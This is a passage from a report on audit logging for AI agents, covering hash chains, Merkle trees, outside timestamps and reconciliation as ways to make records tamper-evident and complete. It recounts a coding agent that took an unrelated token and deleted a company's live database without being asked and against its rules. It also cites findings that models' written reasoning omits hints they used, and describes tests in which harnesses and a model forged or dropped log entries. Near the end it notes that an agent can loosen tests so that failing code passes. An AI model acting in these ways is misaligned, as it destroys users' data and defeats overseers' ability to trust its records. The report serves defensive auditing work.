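| 6. Model's request | Refund on order 7731, amount "40.0" | Nothing |
| 7. Rule check | Refund rule, version 3: 40.0 is under 50, so permitted | Nothing |
| 8. Payment | Received "40.0"; paid €400.00; replied "succeeded" | Nothing |
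| 9. Message to customer | The model's context contains its own request and "succeeded", but not the sum paid | The agent reports a refund of €40 |
| Next day | The shop's bank account shows €400.00 going out | Nothing |

A reviewer with only the transcript and the bank statement would know that something had gone wrong, but would probably guess that the agent had refunded the whole €400 order. The trace rules this out because it shows that the agent requested the right amount and the rule check approved it. The payment program then read the full stop in "40.0" as a thousands separator, as in German number formatting, and turned the amount into 400. The shop therefore has to repair the connection between two programs, and rewriting the agent's instructions would not help.

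Other faults could have left the same transcript. If the model had requested 400 at step 6, that would have meant it misread the order, and the rule check should have stopped the request. If the payment program had replied "€400.00 paid", the agent could have noticed the mistake and alerted someone. A log that kept only the request would make the refund look correct, and one that kept only the payment would wrongly suggest that the agent was at fault.

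Although nobody was careless, the refund also got past the €50 limit without a person's approval. The check compared the limit with the amount the agent sent instead of the amount the payment program was about to pay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' commit adapter checks the exact action just before it happens, but it would catch this error only if it read the amount the way the payment program does.

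### How much to store and what to sample

Recording all these fields takes little storage. A company whose agents complete 10,000 runs a day, with 30 events per run and 4 KB per event, would log 1.2 GB a day. Over 183 days, roughly the AI Act's minimum retention period for high-risk systems, that comes to about 220 GB, which fits on a laptop.

Contexts take up most of the space. If each run makes 15 model calls and each call receives 200 KB of text, storing every context in full takes 3 MB a run, 30 GB a day and about 5.5 TB over the same period, which is 25 times as much as the events take.

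Most of that is repetition, because the software usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every call. If each call adds 25 KB, the contexts grow from 25 KB to 375 KB and average 200 KB. If the company stores each new piece only once, a run needs 375 KB instead of 3 MB, and the total falls to about 690 GB. The entry for each model call then lists, in order, the fingerprints of the pieces sent to the model. The list has to be exact because many agents drop or summarise the older parts of a long conversation, and a reviewer needs to know whether a particular instruction was still in the context.

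AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, daily operations logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Under the AI Act, a company with a high-risk agent could not keep its Article 12 events only in the operations log, because even 90 days is half the minimum retention period.

Monitoring software often saves space by keeping only a sample of runs. Arize, which sells such software, calls sampling normal in observability but "dangerous for record-keeping". If the shop kept 1% of its runs, there would be a 99% chance that the lamp refund was missing from the log. *ComplianceAtlas* treats a log that consists only of samples as a gap under Article 12. OpenTelemetry specifies a few fields that should be recorded at the start of each step, such as the operation and the model's name,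 so that software can decide early whether to keep the trace. But those fields could not have shown that the lamp refund would be ten times too large.

A company should therefore never sample:

- tool calls that change something, with all three versions
- rule checks, including refusals
- approvals and other human interventions
- handoffs and changes of settings
- final effects

The log can keep only a sample of performance measurements and debugging detail, and after a while it can keep fewer of the full contexts from uneventful runs. It is hard to know which runs were uneventful, because a run that only reads data can still do harm. BankGPT changed nothing in any system but gave a customer bad mortgage advice, and the complaint came a month later. A sensible rule would be to keep every context for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and longer where the advice itself can do harm.

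### When responsibility shifts between people and software

A trace like the shop's follows software closely and people only when they press a button. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Current logs mostly hold inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. Many serious failures, the paper argues, come from confusion about who is doing what: a person thinks the software is only advising, or the software's operators think that a person is checking. It calls logs without this information "conformance-insufficient" and proposes a minimum schema of six items. Here they are, applied to a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants:

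| Item | What it might capture in recruitment |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The recruiter begins to reject everyone below a certain score without opening the file |
| Declared and observed role | The instructions call the software an aid, but in practice it decides |
| Oversight checkpoints | The points where a person should review the ranking, and whether they did |
| Repair episodes | The recruiter sees that the software misread a career break and corrects it |
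| Grounding signals | Signs that the recruiter and the software mean the same thing by "relevant experience" |
| Final decision ownership | Who answers for the rejection |

Logs of an agent's actions can leave out human oversight. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, and an ordinary log would not record when a user stopped checking. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed tracing software partly to meet Article 12. Its engineers could then follow exactly what the AI did, but the software recorded use by client organisation, not by person, so nobody could identify an individual overseer. To fix that, the company would have to change its login system and might run into privacy law.

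The evidence for the six-item schema is much weaker than the case that the problem exists. The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and one legal dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Researchers who make up a workflow are likely to give it failures that their schema can record. In *Moffatt*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay in 2024, rejecting its argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. The case fits the theme of ownership well, but the tribunal reached its decision without any such log, and the customer's screenshot of the chat was enough to prove what the chatbot had told him. Neither illustration tests whether reviewers with these six items reach better conclusions than those without them.

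Some of the items would also be hard to collect. A program can log that a recruiter opened a file, but to log an "observed role", somebody has to decide how many files the recruiter can leave unopened before the agent counts as a decision-maker rather than an adviser. A company has an incentive to set that number high.

The legal claim is open to doubt as well. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on what agents' records can prove, accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record, and finds a firmer basis for the claim in Article 14, on human oversight. If the records don't show whether a person was able to intervene, the company cannot use them to prove that its oversight worked. That reading seems better, because Article 12 covers events that the system records automatically, and a gradual loss of attention is not such an event. A company would get much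 of the benefit by logging, for each decision, whether the person opened the material and whether their decision differed from the software's suggestion.

### The database that an agent deleted

The field list can also be tested on a real incident from April 2026. Most of the facts come from two people who were directly involved. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database.

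On Friday 24 April, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. (Some reports give 25 April, the date of Crane's post, but AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives the 24th.) The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. With a single request, it deleted the live database and, as far as PocketOS could see, the backups. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

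PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

| Field | What the two accounts establish | What a log would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and authority | The agent worked for PocketOS on a staging task, with a token that Crane had created to manage web domains | The exact task, and the purpose and limits of the token |
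| Context | Cursor and PocketOS both had rules against destructive commands | Whether those rules were still in the context, and whether anything there linked the volume to live data |
| Tool call as requested | A command asking Railway to delete one volume | The model calls that led to it |
| Policy rule and permission | Railway checked that the token was valid, and the deletion went ahead | Whether Cursor checked the command, and against which rule |
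| Execution and reply | Railway deleted the volume at once | The reply, and what the agent did next |
| Handoffs | None reported | Whether other agents took part |
| Human interventions | Crane reports no request for the deletion and no confirmation step | Whether anyone had switched off approval for such commands |
| Final effect | The live database disappeared, and Railway later restored it | Railway's own list of what the request removed |

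The authority field holds the most useful fact. The token was valid, so Railway's software worked as designed, but the token's owner had meant it for web domains. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why it could do more. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that this one had the widest access available. A log that recorded only "valid token" would not settle their disagreement.

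No single company held the whole trace. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the request like one from a developer's command line or an automatic release script. Railway's log could therefore identify the token but probably not the agent. The agent had written a raw web request instead of going through MCP, so it did not have to pass on a trace identifier. A gateway such as Snowflake's also records only the calls that pass through it. An investigator would have had to match log entries at PocketOS and Railway by time and volume identifier.

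The log entry at PocketOS might not have helped much either, because under the default settings of the OpenTelemetry conventions it would have recorded that the agent ran a command, but not which one. Storing the full command would have given everyone with access to the log a working key to the company's account, because the command contained the token. AWS warns against logging credentials for this reason. The software should replace the token with its fingerprint before it writes the entry, so that an investigator can still tell which token the agent used.

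Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its website. That change would have saved the database, which even a perfect log would not have done.

### The model's own account

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. It also said that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had broken its rules. Crane called this a confession, and many readers took it as one.

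The model's account is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote it after the event, in reply to an accusing question, from the text in its context. An investigator could confirm some of it from a trace by checking the instructions for any request to delete and the tool calls for any visit to the documentation. No entry could confirm that the agent "guessed" unless the agent had written something to that effect before it sent the request.

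Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and there is a case for keeping it in the log. AWS includes "decision rationale" among the standard fields of an agent's log. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, cites a growing need to understand agents' chains of thought after the fact. In Microsoft's example, the email agent's written reasoning might show when it took up the instructions hidden in the web page. In the shop's case, the reasoning might mention a lamp for €40, which would suggest that the model had understood the request.

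Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows why a reviewer cannot treat the absence of a motive in the reasoning as proof that there was none. Some providers also release only a generated summary of the reasoning, so the reviewer cannot read the reasoning itself.

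So the log should include the agent's reasoning as a source of leads for the reviewer. If the reasoning mentions a document, the reviewer can check whether the agent opened it, and if it mentions a rule, whether the rule was in the context. The software should save the reasoning with the step that produced it, separate from any explanation requested later. The reasoning also needs the same protection as the rest of the conversation, since AWS warns that personal data and credentials appear in reasoning too.

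A log with a "decision rationale" field should record who or what wrote each entry. If a manager's reasons for an approval and a model's reasons for a request are in the same column, someone reading them in a dispute two years later may mistake the model's text for a person's.

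## How can a reviewer tell that a log is intact and complete?

The trace of the lamp refund showed where the mistake happened, but only because nobody questioned the trace. In a legal dispute, somebody will question it. The customer's lawyer could ask whether the shop edited an entry after the complaint arrived, and whether the agent made refunds that never reached the log. A log has *integrity* if its entries haven't changed since the software wrote them. It is *complete* if every event that should have produced an entry did. Cryptography can largely rule out edits, but to find missing refunds, the shop needs records that somebody else keeps.

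### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The fingerprints in a hash chain come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data, from a single word to a whole database, into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

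Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(e<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, which is the word "GENESIS" in the library by Ojewale and colleagues.

SHA-256 is impractical to compute on a pocket calculator, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100, and the shop's log holds four refunds.

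| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €25 | 31 × 100 + 25 = 3,125 | 125 |
| 2 | €400 | 31 × 125 + 400 = 4,275 | 275 |
| 3 | €60 | 31 × 275 + 60 = 8,585 | 585 |
| 4 | €15 | 31 × 585 + 15 = 18,150 | 150 |

Suppose someone at the shop changes the second refund to €40 to hide the overpayment. A reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 125 + 40 = 3,915, so the hash should be 915. The log has 275, so verification fails at entry 2.

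The editor could replace 275 with 915. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would give 31 × 915 + 60 = 28,425, or 425 instead of the stored 585. Each repair breaks the next entry, so the editor has to recompute every hash from the edit to the end of the log. (The toy hash is far too weak for real use, because a refund of €1,400 would give the same hash as one of €400.)

### What the chain misses

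The editor can do all that work, because the formula contains no secret and a computer can recompute millions of entries quickly. With 425 stored at entry 3 and 190 at entry 4, the four entries agree again and the log passes. Only someone who had written down the old final hash, 150, would notice the change.

Removing the last entries is even easier, because the editor has nothing to recompute. If the editor deletes entry 4, entries 1 to 3 still verify. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity checks for AI agents, explains that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". This matters because someone hiding a recent mistake will usually want to remove recent entries.

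Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a tool that records which actions coding agents ask to take and whether a policy allows them. When Zhou deleted the newest entries, the tool's checker still reported that the log was intact. In a separate test, Zhou saved a checkpoint (a copy of the log's fingerprint) at 400 entries and let the log grow to 600. The checkpoint revealed a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550, because the remaining 550 entries included all 400 that the checkpoint covered.

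Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. To detect truncation, an auditor also needs the latest hash, and ideally the number of entries, from a source that the log's keeper cannot change. Their design allows for outside copies, but their library's checking function takes only the log file, so it would pass a file with its last fifty entries missing. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard agent log to the IETF, with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. A log in that format would have the same weakness unless the company kept the latest hash elsewhere.

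### Keys, locked storage and outside copies

The AI Act does not explicitly require any of the following protections, so a company can choose them based on whom it may have to convince.

The shop can make the hashes harder to recompute by using a *keyed hash*, in which the software mixes a secret key into every calculation. An editor without the key cannot produce valid hashes. However, anyone who checks a keyed hash needs the same key and could use it to forge entries. A *digital signature* avoids this problem because reviewers check it with a public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

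*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a keyed hash chain against five kinds of tampering, including changed fields, a deleted middle entry and forged hashes. The checker caught all 500 attempts. But each log had only ten entries, and no attempt removed the last one. A key does not help detect that removal, because the remaining entries still have valid hashes.

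The signing key also has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, because otherwise the agent could find it as easily as the PocketOS agent found its token. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer who is building a signing tool, recommends keeping both the key and the signed receipts outside the agent's control. This protects the log from the agent and most employees, but not from the company, which can rewrite an entry and sign the new version.

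A valid signature covers only what the software signed, which may be wrong. Zhou produced receipts with genuine signatures that contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example on the decision or the time. Zhou's own checker initially accepted five kinds of contradiction because it verified the signature without comparing those fields. Zhou also found that the code preparing commands from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined the parts of each command with spaces before hashing, so two commands that printed "a b" and "ab" had the same hash.

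**Write-once storage** accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones, including deletion, until a set date. US brokerage firms have used it for years under the SEC's rule. It prevents changes, whereas a hash chain only reveals them, and it protects even the last entries as soon as they arrive. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, object that its security depends on the device working correctly, and they prefer a log that can be proved to behave correctly. An outside reviewer would also have to ask who set the deletion date, who could switch the protection off, and how long entries waited on the agent's machine before the software copied them to storage.

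The shop can also **send the latest hash to an outside timestamping authority**, a service that adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. If the shop rewrote its March entries in May, any new timestamp would be dated May. According to *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), such a timestamp proves that the hash existed no later than the stated time, but not when the logged event took place.

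If the shop keeps the only copies of its timestamps, it could delete the last week's entries along with their timestamps, and the reviewer would see a shorter but consistent record. The shop should therefore send its hash on a fixed schedule, say every hour, to someone who keeps it, such as its external auditor. If a day's hashes don't arrive, the auditor can ask why the next day.

### Proving one entry out of a million

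To check a plain hash chain against its latest hash, an auditor has to rehash the entries in order, and so must receive other customers' data as well. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

Suppose a log has eight entries and the shop wants to prove that entry 3 is one of them. It gives the auditor entry 3 and three hashes: that of entry 4, that of the pair 1–2, and that of the group 5–8. The auditor then:

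1. hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash of the pair 3–4
2. combines that with the hash of the pair 1–2, which gives the hash of the group 1–4
3. combines that with the hash of the group 5–8, which gives the root
4. compares this root with the one the shop published earlier

If they match, entry 3 was in the log and nobody has changed it since. The auditor can check this without reading any other entry. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Quipu-Log's *Inclusion proofs and consistency proofs*, a guide to logging software built on such trees, gives the same figure. *Right to History* (2026) cites a result by Crosby and Wallach that a log of 80 million events needs about 3 KB of proof.

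A Merkle tree also allows a *consistency proof*, a short list of hashes showing that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one. If an auditor kept Friday's root and the number of entries, the shop could prove on Monday that it had only added to the log since then. If the shop had deleted Friday's last ten entries, it could not produce that proof. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* uses Merkle trees this way for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

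A tree does not remove the need for an outside copy, because the log's keeper can edit an entry and build a new tree with a new root.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) combined most of these techniques and measured what each one added. The recorder writes one event per agent action. The event's fields are largely those an agent's log needs anyway, from the proposed action to its effect, plus the versions of the agent's code and tools that were running. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because it differs between model versions, it may be private, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

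The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch would leave a visible gap. Only this final 32-byte hash and a pointer to the previous one go onto a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. The company keeps the events encrypted and can give an auditor the keys to three of 1,000 events without revealing the rest.

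In the main test, the researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. They edited, deleted and swapped entries, and they also forked the log. In a fork, the log's keeper maintains two versions of the log and can show each to a different reviewer.

| Version of the recorder | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Swaps caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
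| No hashes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chain, trees and blockchain | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed only changes to the last entry, because no later entry could expose them. The 90% detection rate therefore reflects testing ten positions, and an insider could hide the latest event every time. The Merkle trees caught this case because the recorder had already stored the hashes for the final batch. However, the test's 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, while on an ordinary day up to 99 recent events would be in a batch that had not yet closed. The result also depends on the attacker leaving the stored hashes alone, and an attacker with full control of the machine would change them too. The fork test comes closest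 to that case, and only the outside copy caught the forks.

The recorder uses few computing resources. Writing an event took about 48 microseconds in the full version, compared with 20 in a plain text log, and the event's size rose from 272 to 512 bytes. Closing a batch took longer, up to about 30 milliseconds. The researchers estimated the blockchain's cost by measuring 100 transactions on a test network and applying assumed prices. Recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

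The recorder also made searches more accurate. When the researchers searched a plain text log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, of which one was correct. Searching the recorder's structured fields returned only the correct match. This is good evidence for using well-defined fields, but the hashes did not contribute to the improvement. Nearly all the events were artificial, and the real ones were 38 steps from five runs of a coding agent, so the study provides little evidence of how well the recorder would work in a messy incident.

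### Is a blockchain worth it?

At those prices, cost is a weak reason to avoid a blockchain. A company with 300,000 events a day would pay about $7 a day on the cheaper network, or roughly $20 a year if it published one hash an hour. The choice should depend more on whom the reviewer has to trust in each case.

| Where the hash goes | Whom the reviewer has to trust | What the parties must agree on in advance |
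|---|---|---|
| Into a file the company signs | The company | Whose key counts |
| To a timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority |
| Into a transparency log, a public Merkle-tree log | The log's operator | Which log |
| Onto a public blockchain | The network, to stay available and keep its history | No intermediary, but the reviewer must know which account is the company's |

The blockchain has an advantage when two companies dispute what one's agent did to the other and never agreed on a neutral party. That advantage does not apply between a bank and its supervisor, because the supervisor can name an authority or store the hourly hash itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, and say a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on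 an auditor. They did not build or test these alternatives, so their finding that only the blockchain version allowed neutral verification applies only to the versions they built.

Simpler designs exist. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that seals the record of a whole agent run with a signature, a standard outside timestamp and a Merkle log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that timestamping services and transparency logs may offer properties similar to a blockchain's, under different trust assumptions. An outside timestamp seems the sensible default for most companies. A company that worries about relying on one timestamping authority can use two unrelated ones, and it can add a blockchain later if it gains partners who accept neither authority.

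None of these options keeps the log itself safe. If the shop loses its entries or refuses to hand them over, the published hash proves only that a log once existed. The company therefore also needs a second copy of the entries outside the agent's environment.

### Why no hash can reveal a missing event

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all its outgoing email, shows four such emails from the agent's account.

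The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, or the log may have lost the entry. An employee may also have used the agent's account. IMDA advises giving every agent its own identity, which should prevent this. Zhao finds no approval that matches the email but waits to reach a verdict until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, shows who sent it.

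Zhao also proves that the log alone could not have shown whether every email in March had approval. Suppose that in one case the agent sent three approved emails and logged them all, and in another it also sent an unapproved fourth, which it did not log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes and signatures. An auditor who has only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and either "every email had approval" or "one email did not" would be wrong in one of them. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because it works only on the entries in the log.

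It is easier to disprove the firm's claim. One recorded email without approval is enough, provided that the list of approvals is complete.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain reveals false records written by the harness, the program that runs an agent, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. The researchers added a hash chain to a working harness, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never written in 14 others. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

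Log entries can go missing without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model to send a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though each log looked orderly.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to spot the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the untouched ones.

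### How to narrow the gap

The easiest measure is to number events. If the payment program numbers every refund and the shop's log contains refunds 118, 119 and 121, the shop knows to look for number 120. The program that does the work has to assign the numbers, because if the logger numbers events as they arrive, an event it never receives leaves no gap. Deleting the most recent refunds leaves no gap either, so the shop should send its auditor the latest number along with the latest hash.

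A company can also send every tool call through one gateway, which writes its own entry before the action happens. Zhou's tool saves the entry to disk before letting the agent proceed. When Zhou made the log folder read-only, the tool blocked the action. If the system crashes between the two steps, the log may contain an action that never happened, but it won't be missing one that did. Each call took about 85 milliseconds, much longer than writing an entry alone, because the tool also loads and checks the policy and waits for the disk.

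A gateway would have missed the PocketOS agent's raw web request, so the company has to keep the credentials in the gateway and block other routes. In one set of 84 runs, Dai and colleagues put the agents on a network whose only exit was through the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove to an outsider which program is running, but they leave this for future work.

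The strongest check is reconciliation, comparing the log with a record of the same events that someone else wrote. Accountants have long done this with a company's books and its bank statements. They test *occurrence*, whether the recorded events happened, by looking for each one in outside evidence. They test *completeness*, whether all the events were recorded, by checking that each event in the outside evidence also appears in the books.

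The shop could compare its agents' log with the payment company's statement every day:

| Order | Shop's log | Payment company's statement | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7731 | €40.00 | €400.00 | How each program read the amount |
| 7802 | €25.00 | €25.00 | Nothing |
| 7815 | €60.00 | No refund | Whether the refund is late, failed or never happened |
| 7840 | No entry | €35.00 | Who made this refund, and how it avoided the log |

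The hash chain would verify in all four cases. The shop would find order 7840 only by starting from the statement, a step that is easy to forget when a reviewer begins with the log. The comparison also depends on an identifier that both records contain, here the order number. Zhao describes an email whose log entry lacked such an identifier and whose approval records disappeared when the firm moved its storage. Zhao advises auditors to report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and not to treat the missing approval record as proof that nobody approved the email.

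Brömme expresses this check as coverage, C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should exist and M is the number of those with a confirmed record. If the statement shows 1,000 refunds and the log contains a rule check for 990 of them, coverage is 99%. N has to come from a source other than the shop's own log, because counting from the log would give 990 of 990, or 100%. Even a correct figure of 100% leaves out any events that nobody thought to expect.

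Dai and colleagues applied reconciliation to whole agent runs. They kept a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between harness and model, every program that ran and every file that changed. A program then compared the harness's log with this record, looking for invented or changed entries and for missing ones. It caught all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with rules fixed in advance and a different company's model, it caught 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms. The check for missing entries flagged 15 of these logs, all because of real gaps in SWE-agent's logging.

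The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that the program would miss. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded until the researchers allowed each sentence to match only once. The tasks all involved coding and lasted at most seven minutes, so longer work in other fields may produce more false alarms.

The company running the agent also controlled the second record and could have rewritten it. To test this, the researchers asked the model's provider for its own copies of 708 calls, and every copy matched theirs exactly. A company that gets its model through an API may therefore have an outside record of what its agent received and answered, if the provider keeps the calls long enough and will share them.

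The provider's copies do not show what the agent did with an answer, so a company has to find an outside record for each kind of action, such as the mail gateway's log for emails or the hosting company's log for deletions. Some actions have no obvious outside record. If an agent reads a confidential file on the company's own server, for example, the company has to rely on the server's log, which its own administrators control.

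## What changes when AI agents do the development work?

An agent may have built both the server's log and the program that checks it. BankGPT's audit trail was based on the assumption that people wrote the code and could explain it later, but people now write little of the code at the leading AI companies.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) adds that each engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Saying that a model led the work is a stronger claim than saying it wrote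 the code, because a model can write every line of a project that a person designed. The claim is also harder to check, and Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz puts "leads" in quotation marks when he cites the figure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, spent 11 weeks studying how AI has affected Anthropic's progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate comes from interviews and informal Slack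 polls, and METR has found that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### What a commit leaves out

Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version. Each saved change, called a commit, holds the new state of the files, the names of an author and a committer, the dates, a short message and the hash of the previous commit. Git's history is therefore a hash chain, but Git doesn't check who the author is. Anyone can enter any name in the settings, and the chain protects that name even if it is false.

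Suppose that after the mortgage complaint, an engineer at the bank asks a coding agent to correct how BankGPT estimates what a customer can afford. The agent changes 1,200 lines in an hour. It saves them with the message "Fix affordability estimate" under the name "build-bot", an account that all the bank's coding agents and release scripts share. In the autumn, somebody notices that the new estimate counts bonuses as regular income.

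The investigator looks up the commit's author and finds build-bot, which has made several thousand other changes. Nothing in the commit identifies the agent, the model behind it or the engineer who started the work. The bank could instead let agents use each engineer's own account, but then the commit would look like the engineer's work. Some coding tools add a line to the commit message naming the model as a co-author. That helps, but an engineer can delete the line, and it doesn't include the agent's settings.

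The commit also doesn't record what the engineer asked the agent to do. If the engineer asked it to use basic salary only, the agent made a mistake. If the engineer never mentioned bonuses, the bank gave it an incomplete instruction. The code is identical in both cases. An investigator could ask a human author what the instruction was, but an agent could only offer a reconstruction, like the one PocketOS got from the agent that deleted its database.

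Crosley makes the same complaint from a programmer's point of view in *Session is the commit message*. An agent may read 200 files, weigh three approaches and reject two for specific reasons, and the commit message will still be "refactor auth module".

Approval by a named colleague is now much weaker evidence that a second person understood the change. At Anthropic's ratio, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful work, would need more than 11 hours to review one day's output. The reading speed and line counts are made up, but no plausible values would make the review fit into a normal day.

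Anthropic also relies on automated checks. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who argues that production code by Claude "should have a higher bar" than human code. Cherny says the company's guardrails include many tests and style rules, automated code and security reviews, and programs that Claude runs daily to try to break the software. Several of these checks depend on the model that wrote the code. They are a sensible way to find ordinary bugs, but a weaker safeguard against mistakes the model doesn't recognise.

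### What a record of an agent's change should hold

| | In the bank's commit | What the record should add |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Nothing | The engineer's request and any later corrections, word for word |
| Responsible person | build-bot | The engineer who started the session, and a separate identity for the agent |
| Agent | Nothing | Model version, standing instructions, tools and settings |
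| Starting point | Hash of the previous commit | Nothing more |
| Work session | A four-word message or less | A fingerprint of the full transcript, and where the bank stores it |
| Tests | Nothing | Which tests ran, with what result, and which ones the agent wrote or changed |
| Review | Nothing | Each reviewer, human or model, with the version they saw and the parts they opened |
| Use | Nothing | The releases, or training runs, that included the change |

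Tools for part of this exist. Crosley describes Memento, an open-source extension that attaches the transcript of an agent's session to the commit as a Git note. But Git keeps notes outside the commit, so anyone with access can rewrite one without changing the commit's hash. Git also doesn't send notes to a shared server by default. And when a team combines an agent's small commits into one, as many do, the new commit has a new hash and the notes stay attached to the old commits. It is more reliable to write the transcript's fingerprint in the commit message, which the hash covers, and keep the transcript itself in the bank's log.

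The session transcript is better evidence of facts, such as what the engineer asked for and which files the agent opened, than of why the agent made its choices. A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it, so Crosley's view that the session captures the agent's reasons is too generous.

The row on tests is there because an agent can make a failing test pass by fixing the code or loosening the test, and the build system shows a pass either way. A simple rule could flag every session that changed both the code and its tests.

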